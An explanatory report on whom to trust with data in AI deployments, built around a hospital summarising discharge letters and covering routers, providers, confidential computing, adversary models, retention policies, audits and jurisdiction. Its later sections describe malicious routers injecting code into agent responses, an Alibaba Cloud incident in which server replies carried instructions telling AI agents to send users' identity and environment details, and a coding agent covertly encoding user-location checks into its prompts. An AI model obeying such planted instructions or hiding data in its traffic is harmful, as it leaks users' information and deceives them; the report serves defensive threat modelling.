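# Deciding whom to trust with data and computation in AI deployments

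## The parties in an AI deployment and what each can see

When someone sends a question to a chat assistant, or to any program built on a language model, the text usually passes through the computers of several companies before an answer comes back. The company whose name the user sees may have built little more than the interface. A second company may run the model on machines rented from a third, which bought the chips from a fourth. Each has some power over the text, and the user has often agreed to terms with only one of them. Deciding whom to trust with data starts with identifying these parties and what each can read, change, keep, delay or refuse.

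Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened during a stay, which medicines changed and what has to happen next. The letters hold names, diagnoses and sometimes things a patient has told nobody else, and the hospital owes those patients confidentiality. It also has good reason to want the tool. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a study at five London sites in which physicians checked discharge summaries of past cases against the full records. Among summaries by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 26.2% scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or wrong information, compared with 45.1% of those by clinicians. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes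 drafting summaries from patients' notes at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five hospitals in northwest London, with OpenAI's GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Physicians would have signed eight of the nine test summaries with at most minor changes. The hospital in the example has not yet decided whether to use a cloud service in the same way or run a model on its own machines.

### From the doctor's screen to the chip

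When a doctor pastes a letter into the summarising tool and submits it, the doctor can read the text, and so can the hospital's computer administrators and any program on the device with access to the screen or clipboard. If any of them leaks the text, protections further along the route don't help.

The tool sends the letter to the company that built the tool, the application developer. The developer adds instructions for the model, and its staff can read, alter, log or delay the text. Applications also tend to gather more than the user typed. In the Imperial project, after removing names and dates, Carenzo and colleagues joined the relevant notes from a whole hospital stay into one file and stored it in a cloud search index. The software fetched the file by patient number to build the prompt (the text that goes to the model). Someone who asked only which company ran the model would have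 missed the copy in the search index.

The developer may buy access to models directly from an inference provider (a company that runs trained models, on its own or rented machines, and answers requests) or go through a router, a service that takes requests through one interface and forwards them to one of many providers. A router saves the developer from keeping an account with each provider, but it adds another party that can read the requests and responses. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a router ends the encrypted connection from the client and opens a new one to the provider. In between, the prompt, the response and any passwords in them are in the router's memory as plain text, where the operator can copy them or rewrite the response. The client cannot tell the provider's response from a substitute. Rewriting is most dangerous when the model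 works as an agent, because its responses then contain commands that software on the user's machine carries out, and one altered command is enough to run an attacker's code there.

Some operators do this. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free routers and found nine that injected malicious code. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one drained cryptocurrency from a researcher's account. The paid routers came from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify storefronts and the free ones from public communities, so the code-injection rate of about 2% is little evidence about large, established services.

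OpenRouter, a large router, states in its published terms that it stores prompts and responses only if the customer opts in, and it gives a 1% discount to customers who let it use them to improve its product. There are exceptions for suspected child sexual abuse material, and for certain endpoints where OpenRouter or the provider may keep any request to prevent abuse. OpenRouter stores metadata, such as prompt length and response time, for every request. It screens for child sexual abuse material even under zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and responses after answering a request. It also samples a small number of prompts to sort them into categories. Screening and sorting both involve processing the text, so a promise not to store prompts still allows a system to process them. If a customer organisation turns on logging, its administrators can view every member's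 logged prompts. OpenRouter's terms don't cover the providers behind it. Each provider has its own terms, which OpenRouter lists, and they range from no routine storage to keeping the text for a set period and possibly training on it.

The inference provider runs the model. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for more private model serving, points out that a provider that controls both the hardware and the software of its servers can read all the data in plain text. The provider can also keep the text outside its log files. While processing a prompt, the server stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, to avoid computing them again, and *OpenPcc* cites work showing that the prompt can be rebuilt from them. The provider can answer with a cheaper model than the customer paid for, or not answer at all. Refusals can happen without malice. For example, the default content filter on Imperial's GPT-4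 service blocked some prompts because it classed their language as violent, and Carenzo and colleagues had to install a custom configuration.

Many providers rent their machines. The model then runs in a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that can share one physical machine with others, and the cloud company that owns the hardware can examine the virtual machine's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) says that even a cloud company that bars its staff from reading customers' data typically keeps a control plane, a set of administration interfaces through which staff can shut a service down, duplicate it or change its security settings. Encryption does not prevent a shutdown. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says that the company's own protected design does not stop whoever runs the machines from refusing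 to start a job or killing it.

The chip maker never handles the letter, but everything above depends on its processor. A processor that leaks data between programs will do so whatever the provider promised. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor or machine that hardware isolates from the machine's owner, and its users explicitly rely on the chip maker for that isolation. Apple designs the chips for its own private AI cloud and also runs the service. *OpenPcc* objects to this arrangement because the company that the hardware should restrain also vouches for the hardware.

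The summary comes back by the same route, so every party that could read or alter the letter can do the same to the summary. Parties that hold only encrypted text still learn something about the exchange. Xie and colleagues built a router whose operator cannot read the traffic, and they report that the operator still learns the length and timing of the prompt and response, the account, the chosen provider, and whether the request succeeded.

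A hospital can cut out most of these companies by running the model itself. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026) describes running openly available models on two graphics processors inside a Swiss hospital, so that no outside provider handled the records. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that ran a much larger model on its own premises and had 1,028 users over five months. A hospital that does this has to pay for hardware, engineers and electricity, and a single hospital cannot compete with the server infrastructure of a company like OpenAI, according to *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, a survey from a German university hospital. Self-hosting also still involves the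 hospital's own administrators, the chip maker and whoever trained the model.

### What there is to lose

The letter and its summary are the obvious data to protect, but logs need separate attention because they last. A prompt may pass through memory in seconds, while a thief, a curious employee or a court can get at a log later. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* recounts how the New York Times's copyright lawsuit compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats.

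Training data can leave a hospital by accident or on purpose. A provider may train its next model on customers' prompts, and models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training text. A hospital may also hand over a dataset so that someone can adapt a model to its work. Burn and colleagues did this kind of training in-house, using 4,442 past cases. A hospital that paid an outside firm to do the same would give that firm thousands of records at once, a much larger exposure than sending one letter at a time.

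The model weights, the numbers learned in training, are enough to run the model, so anyone who copies them has the product. This worries the model's owner, who may have to place the weights on a cloud company's machines or inside a customer's building. NVIDIA warns that the host is also at risk, because a tenant's software may contain malicious code and try to break into the host. So the hospital is one of several parties with reason to be wary of the others.

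### Four things to trust a party for

Saying that a hospital trusts its provider doesn't specify what it trusts the provider for. The hospital may rely on the provider for secrecy (nobody outside an agreed group reads the text), correct results, availability (answers arrive in time), or use of the data only for the agreed purpose.

Computer security has long worked with three of these under the names confidentiality, integrity and availability. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, write integrity as an equation:

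Output = Program(Input)

Here the input is the letter as the doctor sent it, the program is the model the hospital agreed to, and the output is the summary that arrives. The equation fails if a router rewrites the letter, the provider swaps the model, or anyone edits the summary on its way back. The summary can be wrong even when the equation holds, because language models make mistakes even when no one tampers with them, so a guarantee of correct computation does not replace a doctor who checks the summary.

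Agreed use is easy to overlook because a party can violate it while meeting every other requirement. A provider might keep the letters from outsiders, return each summary promptly and unaltered, and still train a model on the letters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include an additional, optional requirement that the data owner be able to audit whether the system processes the data only for inference and does not save, copy or log them in a way that allows later access. Without such an audit, the data may still be safe, but the data owner has to trust the model owner.

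The four also depend on one another. Allen and colleagues give the example of a medical question sent over a perfectly private channel to a program that someone has set up to forward prompts to an insurance company. The question leaks because of an integrity failure at the receiving end, so a promise of secrecy is worth little without some assurance about which program is running.

### Trusted is not the same as trustworthy

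In computer security, a trusted party is one whose failure or dishonesty could break the protection, whether or not it deserves to be relied on. A trustworthy party is one that will not fail. Liu and colleagues caught nine routers injecting code. Anyone who sent work through those routers trusted them completely in this sense, but the routers were not trustworthy. A careful designer wants few trusted parties and good evidence that each is trustworthy.

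The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards agency, mentions only hardware, firmware and software. People belong in it too, because an administrator with the right password can undo the protections that the hardware and software provide.

Each claim has its own base. If the hospital uses a commercial tool, its claim that no outsider misuses the letters rests on the developer's servers and staff, the router, the provider's operating systems and administrators, the cloud company and the chips. The claim that summaries arrive within a minute rests on all of those plus the network and the power supply. Designers try to shrink the base because a small one is easier to inspect. Xie and colleagues got the part of their router that handles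 readable text down to 851 lines of code, but they still count the chip's built-in root of trust and the client-side program that checks the router before sending anything as part of the base.

### Why the server has to read the prompt

Companies often answer questions about privacy by saying that they encrypt everything. Three terms help in understanding this claim. A key is a long number that controls a cryptographic operation. For example, only someone who holds the right key can decrypt a message. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data of any length, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. A digital signature is a value computed from a message with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the message and that it has not changed since.

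Encryption at rest protects stored data, so a thief who steals the disk can't read it without the key. It does little against the people who control the server, because the running server has access to the key. Encryption in transit protects data only while it travels over the network between two endpoints. The doctor's text crosses at least three such connections, from device to developer, developer to router, and router to provider, and it is decrypted at the end of each one. The padlock in the doctor's browser shows only that the first connection is encrypted.

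An ordinary model server has no encryption in use, which would protect data even while a processor works on them. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and multiplies those by its weights, layer after layer. The multiplication needs the true numbers, because arithmetic on numbers scrambled by ordinary encryption produces noise. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat full access to inputs, outputs and weights as a requirement for running the model. Schemes that compute on encrypted data do exist, but *OpenPcc* cites one that produces about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 300-token summary would take 25 minutes.

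A provider can therefore truthfully say that it encrypts data at rest and in transit, and still read every letter. Hardware isolation partly closes this gap. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says that it can shrink the trusted computing base and recommends it as a complement to encryption at rest and in transit, but notes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications. The hospital can combine promises from the provider, tests of whether the provider keeps them, isolated hardware, and cryptography that hides the data or proves the result. It can also share less data, as Imperial did when it removed names and dates before any notes reached the model.

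## From trust assumptions to a threat model

A hospital that writes "we trust our AI provider" into its risk assessment has made an assumption that nobody can check. A threat model makes the assumption specific by stating what the hospital wants to protect, from whom, what those people can do, and which attacks the hospital has decided to leave out. For the discharge letters, it might read: "The letters must stay secret from the provider's staff, who can read everything on the servers but do not change the software. We leave out attacks on the chips and the provider cutting off our service." A colleague can then object to particular parts. For example, staff who administer servers usually can change the software, and the threat model doesn't cover wrong summaries.

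Much of a threat model depends on how badly each party might behave. Cryptographers have standard terms for this. They developed them for protocols, which are the step-by-step procedures that parties agree to follow when they compute something together.

### How badly a party might behave

An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) party follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn from everything it sees. An honest-but-curious provider runs the right model on the letter and returns the true output, but it might also keep the letter and try to work out who the patient is. Lindell's *Secure Multiparty Computation*, a survey of methods for computing jointly on private data, treats privacy and correctness as separate requirements. Honest-but-curious parties threaten only privacy because, as Cybernetica's *The Many Flavors of Multiparty Computation* points out, the result is always correct if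 everyone follows the procedure. A threat model that assumes such parties therefore leaves out the router that rewrites responses and the provider that swaps in a cheaper model.

A malicious party may deviate from the procedure in any way. It can send false results, stop halfway, or feed the other parties odd inputs to see how they react. Protection against malicious parties also covers every milder case, but it requires more computation and communication.

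Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed a model in between. A covert party will cheat in any way but doesn't want to get caught, so it cheats only if detection is unlikely. A protocol against covert parties only has to expose cheating with some fixed probability, called the deterrence factor, rather than make cheating impossible. Suppose a customer already knows the right output for one request in ten and checks those. A provider that falsifies one response at random then has a 10% chance of getting caught.

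These terms all describe what a party chooses to do, but in two common cases the party never chose to cheat. In the first, intruders break into the provider's systems. If they only copy files, the effect resembles that of a curious provider, except that they also get whatever the provider has stored from earlier months. If they control the servers, they can also change the software, so the hospital should treat the provider as malicious, even if its managers are decent. In the second, the law compels the provider to hand over data, as happened to OpenAI with its 20 million chats. A provider can hand over only what it has kept or can still collect, so in both cases the amount of data exposed depends heavily on how much it stores.

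### When parties pool what they know

Parties collude when they pool information they were supposed to keep apart. For example, the hospital could split each letter into two shares, each meaningless alone, and give one to each of two companies that compute on the shares together. If the companies combine their shares, they can read the letter. They can do this while following every step of the protocol, so the hospital would probably see nothing unusual.

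Protocol designers therefore state how many parties may be corrupt, meaning under the control of a single attacker or working together. An honest-majority assumption allows fewer than half to be corrupt. A dishonest-majority protocol still protects the honest parties when all the others are corrupt. With three companies, an honest-majority protocol tolerates one corrupt company, while a dishonest-majority protocol tolerates two. Assuming an honest majority makes protocols more efficient because they can rely mostly on simple splitting of the data. According to Cybernetica, general protocols for a dishonest majority also need cryptographic tools that depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, and those tools are usually less efficient.

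The reference notes *secure multiparty computation* list what theorists proved in the late 1980s about malicious parties. If fewer than a third are corrupt (at most three in a group of ten), the group can compute any function with perfect security, so even unlimited computing power would not help the attacker. If fewer than half are corrupt (at most four of the ten), the group can still compute any function, with a tiny chance of failure. If all but one may be corrupt (nine of the ten), security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, and a cheater can abort the computation.

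These limits are numbers of parties, which are easy to miscount. Three servers owned by one company don't provide an honest majority against that company. Three separate companies may not provide one against an intruder if they share an administrator or all run the same vulnerable software.

### What four published designs leave out

The choice of assumption largely determines what a security design can promise. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, present a system called Talaria that hides prompts and responses from the cloud company running the model. The steps that handle readable text run in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware encrypts against the host. The heavy multiplications by the model's weights W run on the cloud's ordinary graphics processors. Before the confidential machine sends out the numbers E that represent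 the text, it adds a random mask M, and the cloud multiplies the sum:

(E + M)W = EW + MW

The confidential machine then subtracts MW, which it can compute from products the cloud supplied during setup, to get the true result EW. In the tests, an attack that recovered over 97% of the words and word pieces in unprotected prompts recovered 1.34% when Talaria protected them.

The subtraction works only if the cloud is honest. If the cloud returns anything other than (E + M)W, the confidential machine still subtracts MW and continues with a wrong number. Huang and colleagues say that they do not defend against a "fully malicious or compromised" provider, which might send malformed messages or bypass the check on which software is running. They also exclude physical attacks, supply-chain tampering, denial of service, and side channels, which are leaks through timing, memory access patterns, and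 the like. The exclusion of compromised providers matters most for the hospital, because an intruder taking control of a well-meaning provider's servers was probably one of its original worries.

*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting them. Keeping the query secret therefore requires no trust in the server's hardware or software, and no assumption about who colludes with whom. Someone who copied everything on the server would get only encrypted queries. But encryption does not show that the server did the right computation, so *Cerium* also assumes an honest-but-curious server and puts wrong results out of scope. It also leaves out metadata, such as input size and the number of tokens generated. A hospital that used such a service to summarise letters could keep their contents secret and still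 receive a summary that omits a change of medicine.

*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which several parties jointly run an image-recognition model on private inputs. It guards against wrong results even if all but one of the parties are malicious. The protocol needs a helper, a party outside the group that has no input and receives no output. The helper must be honest-but-curious and must not collude with anyone in the group. It prepares random numbers in advance, which saves the others work. On a local network, the system ran 2.3 to 6.8 times faster than earlier ones that tolerate as many malicious parties without a helper, though other changes to the protocol contributed to the speedup. The helper also provides fairness, meaning that either everyone gets the output or nobody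 does. Without the helper, a cheater can take the output and quit before the others receive theirs.

What the group gives up becomes clear from how the protocol hides a private value x. The helper knows a random mask λ, and every party in the group sees only the masked value:

m = x + λ

If any party passes m to the helper, the helper can compute x = m − λ. So in a group of ten, nine malicious parties cannot recover the tenth party's input from the masked values, but any one of them working with the helper can.

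NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for people who install such systems, lists what each party in a deployment is relied on to do and what it must not get. For example, the company operating the machines has to keep them available and launch the software correctly, but must never get the unencrypted weights or decrypted memory contents. The system protects against a host administrator who tries to read that memory and a thief who copies the weights from a disk. It does not protect against malicious software that the model provider put into the virtual machine, flaws in the program that runs the model, side channels, physical attacks or denial of service. The protection can also fail if a compromised administrator controls attestation (the hardware-signed report of which software is running) or the release of keys.

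NVIDIA's list of exclusions also includes logging by the application, which is easy to miss. The developer's program can write each letter to an ordinary log file even when the hardware works as advertised.

### Would cheating ruin the provider?

Huang and colleagues argue that a cloud company can be treated as honest but curious because its business relies on customers' trust. Any detected tampering would destroy that trust, so the company has good reason to follow the protocol. They add that earlier papers on confidential inference made the same assumption, which makes systems easier to compare but is little evidence of how providers behave.

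The economic argument has some force, and a little algebra shows how far it reaches. Suppose that cheating brings the provider a gain G if nobody notices and a loss L if somebody does, and that the chance of detection is ε, the deterrence factor from before. On average, cheating pays when

(1 − ε)G > εL

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider would lose a hundred times as much from exposure as it could gain by cheating. A 1% chance of detection would then be just enough to deter it, but a 0.1% chance would be too low. Huang and colleagues use this argument only to rule out tampering, and rely on the mask to stop the cloud from reading the data. That use is reasonable, because a large company has a lot to lose and customers can sometimes detect tampering by comparing outputs.

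People often apply the same argument to a provider that can read everything, but it is much weaker there. Copying a letter doesn't change the summary the provider returns, and if ε is close to zero, hardly any loss is large enough to deter copying. Planting fake secrets and watching for their use can raise ε somewhat, as the study of malicious routers did with bait credentials. L can also be small, as it was with those routers, because an anonymous online marketplace seller can close one shop and open another. Within a large company, an employee who sells patient records keeps the gain while the employer bears most of the loss.

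The argument from reputation is weakest for breaches. Protecting its reputation gives a provider a reason to spend money on security, which should make break-ins rarer, but the intruder has no stake in that reputation. Court orders are similar, because the provider may hand over data against its own commercial interest.

Someone who detects cheating also has to convince other people that it happened. In the original covert model, a victim could catch a cheat without being able to prove it to anyone. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) builds on work from 2012 that lets the honest party produce a proof of cheating that any third party can check. Customers of AI providers rarely have such proof and usually depend on somebody's screenshots and tests.

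An incident at Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud company, came to light in December 2026. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) recounts that a developer had been using an AI agent with the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when ordinary queries began to fail. Some returned a 7,153-byte block of English text addressed to the agent. The text instructed the agent to send information the queries didn't need: the computer's login name, the developer's email address from the version-control software, the public IP address, the address of the code repository, and the agent's task, operating instructions and available tools.

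The developer sent nothing and looked for the source. The server had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and his computer held no extra certificate that would have let someone in the middle rewrite the traffic. *阿里云被曝CLI钓鱼提示词注入？*, a 2026 report on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), adds that the text also appeared when he used a different program, as long as the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string, and disappeared when he changed the version number in that string. These were one person's tests on one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result, but the company then confirmed the practice.

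Alibaba Cloud described it as a security measure. The company said that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered its risk controls, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment the task was running in. It said it wanted to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use and would use the information only for security. It promised to take such countermeasures in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop using prompts for them. The explanation doesn't fully fit the developer's tests, in which a single request with the right identifying string also returned the prompt, although the earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged his setup. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent sent the data, and the company has not said whether it received any.

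An honest-but-curious provider studies only what customers send it. Alibaba Cloud tried to get the customer's software to send more, so it doesn't fit that description even if the company's explanation is entirely true. A hospital whose agent can open patient files needs a threat model in which the provider's responses may contain instructions that the agent should refuse.

Anthropic had done something comparable on a smaller scale. From 2 April 2026, its coding agent, Claude Code, checked whether the user's computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether its traffic went through any of 147 listed domains, many belonging to Chinese companies and AI laboratories. *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude Code hid the findings in the prompt it sent to Anthropic by changing the date format and replacing an apostrophe with a near-identical character. The release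 notes never mentioned the checks. After a user took the program apart and published the finding, a member of the Claude Code team said that the code was an experiment against unauthorised resale of accounts and against distillation, the training of other models on Claude's output, and that the next release would remove it.

Alibaba then barred its staff from using Claude Code at work from 10 July, according to *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026). Covert behaviour therefore had consequences for a provider, consistent with the reputation argument, but only after about three months, and only because the code ran on users' own machines, where one of them could inspect it. The same check on Anthropic's servers would have been far harder to find. Alibaba also develops competing models, and its newspaper, the South China Morning Post, published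 Shen's report, so the ban is weak evidence of how an ordinary customer would react.

### The arithmetic of a chain and a split

Breaches, court orders and undetected misuse are hard to predict for any one company, but simple probabilities show how the risk adds up across several. The rates below are assumptions chosen for illustration.

Suppose that a letter passes through four parties, that each can read it, and that each has a 2% chance per year of exposing it. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes the letter in a year is

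1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%

Removing one of the four parties lowers the total chance of exposure to 5.9%. If one of the four is a careless company with a 10% chance, the total rises to 15.3%, so a single bad choice can matter more than the length of the chain. If all four keep the letter for five years at the original 2%, the total reaches about 33%, which is a good argument for deleting it promptly.

Now suppose the hospital splits the data between two such parties, so that both must fail before anyone can read the letter. With independent failures the chance is

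0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

That is nearly 200 times smaller than for the chain. But suppose there is also a 1% chance per year of some event that exposes both shares at once. Both companies might rent servers from the same cloud or run the same faulty software, a court might have power over both, or one might buy the other. Collusion belongs here too, since it takes only one agreement. The chance becomes

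0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0004 ≈ 1.04%

The shared cause makes the split 26 times weaker and accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. Adding a third party, so that all three must fail, would cut the risk from independent failures to 0.0008% but leave the total at about 1%. The hospital would do better to find a second company with a different cloud, different software and a different owner.

In a chain, shared causes have the opposite effect. If the four parties could only fail together, and each still had a 2% chance of failing, the total risk would be 2% instead of 7.8%. Using one supplier for everything can therefore make sense when every party sees the whole letter anyway, but it is a mistake when the protection depends on keeping the parties apart.

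Splitting also makes the service easier to interrupt, because a simple two-way split needs both companies to be working. If each has a 2% chance of being down when a doctor needs a summary, and their outages are independent, the service is unavailable about 4% of the time.

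## Judging a provider by contracts, audits and jurisdiction

The 2% failure rate in those calculations was an assumption. A hospital choosing a provider has to judge how likely that company is to fail, and it usually starts with the contract, a list of subcontractors, retention terms and audit reports.

### What the provider signs

Under EU law, the hospital is a controller because it decides why and how to use the patients' data, and the AI provider is a processor because it handles the data on the hospital's behalf. Article 28 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires a written contract between them, usually called a data processing agreement. In it, the provider agrees to process the data only on the hospital's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality and take appropriate security measures. The provider must also give the hospital the information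 needed to show compliance, and allow audits and inspections.

The deletion clause requires the provider to delete or return the data only when the service ends. That may be years after the hospital sent a given letter, so a processing agreement alone doesn't mean that prompts are deleted once the model has answered. The clause on purpose is stronger. A provider that decides for itself to use the letters for something else, such as training a model, becomes a controller for that use and takes on a controller's full legal duties, although these can be enforced only if someone discovers the use.

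The provider needs the hospital's written permission to use subcontractors that handle the data, called sub-processors. If the hospital gives general permission, the provider must announce changes so that the hospital can object. The provider must also impose the same obligations on each sub-processor, and it remains fully liable to the hospital if a sub-processor fails to meet them.

The EDPB, the joint board of the EU's data protection regulators, says in *Opinion 22/2024* (2024) that a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every sub-processor at hand, however far down the chain and however low the risk. This is partly because a company in the middle of the chain may go bankrupt or stop responding. The hospital may rely on what its provider says about these companies, but it has to investigate further if the information looks incomplete or wrong, and check more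 closely when the risk is high. The hospital remains responsible for the decision to accept a sub-processor.

The list can include parties that customers overlook. For requests to its US and EU addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt the connection within the chosen region. A hospital that counted only OpenAI and the company that hosts its cloud servers would have missed Cloudflare, whose systems handle the hospital's letters in readable form.

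### Zero data retention and its exceptions

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and longer if the law requires. It doesn't train on data from business customers who connect through its programming interface (API) unless they opt in. Under ZDR it leaves their content out of the logs, but customers need prior approval, and OpenAI lists a number of exceptions:

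- Some functions store data even when ZDR is on. If the hospital uploads a file of letters, submits a batch for overnight processing or fine-tunes a model, OpenAI may keep that material until the hospital deletes it.
- OpenAI may hold an encrypted KV cache (the intermediate results from processing a prompt) on its graphics processors for up to 24 hours.
- If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for staff to review.
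- OpenAI can withdraw ZDR on particular models from a particular customer, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read prompts that its classifiers flag.
- Outside tools that the model calls have retention policies of their own.

ZDR terms can also change when a new model comes out. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days since 9 June 2026, including for customers who had ZDR. It argues that some misuse shows up only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text, and a small group of reviewers can open flagged conversations only through a route that records every access. A hospital with ZDR could keep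 using older models as before, but had to turn on retention to use the most capable ones.

Some customers could not accept this, and OpenAI took the opposite course, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the content stays in storage that the customer controls, automated software searches it for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of an alert. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* set out a similar arrangement, in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Eligible customers got zero data retention back on two of the restricted models until the system was ready.

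Both designs reduce what a curious employee at the provider can see, but the provider's software still reads the text. Customers also cannot see whether the provider keeps its promises, which is a reason to test them with planted secrets.

### Who secures which part

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under a shared responsibility model. The cloud company typically secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates one customer from another. The customer secures its accounts, passwords, permissions and applications. If the hospital leaves the search index that holds its patients' notes open to the internet, the hospital is at fault for the leak, which won't appear in the cloud company's audit reports.

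Moving logs to the customer also gives the customer new duties. Under Anthropic's new system, alerts about misuse go to the customer and no one at Anthropic reads them, so the customer has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank already has people for this, but a hospital may not, and it would also have to protect a store of sensitive prompts.

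### What the auditors check

Providers often display badges from outside audits. Each audit scheme examines controls (measures such as requiring a second engineer to approve every software change), but the schemes differ in who does the examining, how long it lasts and what it covers.

| Scheme | Who checks | Period | Against what | What a clean result leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | A licensed accounting firm | A single date | Criteria from the US accountants' institute (AICPA), which the company meets with controls of its own choosing | Whether staff follow the controls in practice |
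| SOC 2 Type II | A licensed accounting firm | Usually 3 to 12 months | The same criteria | Anything outside the sample, the period or the chosen scope |
| ISO 27001 | A certification body | Three years, with yearly check-ups | An international standard for managing information security | Whether a particular measure would stop an attack |
| ISO 42001 | A certification body | Three years, with yearly check-ups | An international standard for managing AI, covering matters such as roles and impact assessments | How a model behaves, or who can read prompts |
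| FedRAMP | An independent assessor, with government review | An initial assessment, then continuing monitoring | NIST's catalogue of security controls, over 300 of them at the middle level | Any version of the service outside the authorised system |

A SOC 2 Type II report is more useful than a Type I because the auditor looks for evidence that people did what the company described. But the company chooses the scope, and only the security criteria are compulsory. It can leave out the confidentiality and privacy criteria, which a hospital would care about most. The audit may also exclude subcontractors, in which case the hospital has to ask for their reports separately.

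Auditors work largely from samples. Suppose a provider granted access to customer data 1,000 times in a year, 2% of those grants were improper, and the auditor examined 25 at random. The chance that all 25 look fine is

0.98^25 ≈ 60%

So a clean report is decent evidence against widespread sloppiness, but it does little to rule out a rare lapse, and one may be enough to expose the letters.

All this assumes an honest audit. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that sells software for preparing such audits, of faking them. deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company produced false evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms rubber-stamped. According to Sacra's investor research report *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, the allegations cover 493 nearly identical SOC 2 reports.

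Delve denied the accusation, saying that independent auditors write the final reports. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company also said that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. TechInformed reports that customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network, and that Delve soon offered them all free re-audits and penetration tests. The accusation remains unproven, but even in the arrangement Delve describes, an auditor who depends on a software company for referrals has a reason to be lenient.

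LiteLLM, a Delve customer that makes router software, had advertised both SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification. In late March, credential-stealing malware got into the open-source version of its software. Shortly afterwards, LiteLLM dropped Delve, which had handled its certification twice, as Digital Today reports. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, its chief executive, Dholakia, announced a new certification with a rival of Delve's and a search for independent auditors. The company has since issued an updated SOC 2 report. None of these accounts ties the malware to faked evidence, and an honest SOC 2 audit might not have prevented it. But developers who chose LiteLLM for its certifications got less assurance than those certifications suggested.

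A hospital can protect itself a little by asking for the full audit report instead of the badge. It can look up the auditor, check that the dates and the described system match the service it is buying, and read the list of exceptions. A report with no details specific to the provider is a bad sign.

### Whose courts can reach the data

Even an honest, well-audited provider has to obey the courts that have power over it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 settled that a provider under US jurisdiction, when served with a warrant or other legal process, must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data are stored. Storing data in Frankfurt therefore doesn't put them out of reach of US authorities if an American company holds them. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go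 to US authorities without French approval, though he said this had never happened.

European law may forbid what the American order requires, so the provider may have to choose which law to break, and the hospital has no say in the choice. Some providers write into their contracts that they will follow the customer's instructions unless a law or "binding order of a governmental body" requires otherwise. The EDPB considers that such a clause doesn't release the provider from its GDPR obligations and can't be treated as an instruction from the customer. It tells both sides to consider foreign law before they sign.

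Location promises also need careful reading, because they may cover where data is stored but not where it is processed. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but promises to run the model in the selected region only for the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a London hospital selects the United Kingdom, its letters are stored there, but the model may process them elsewhere.

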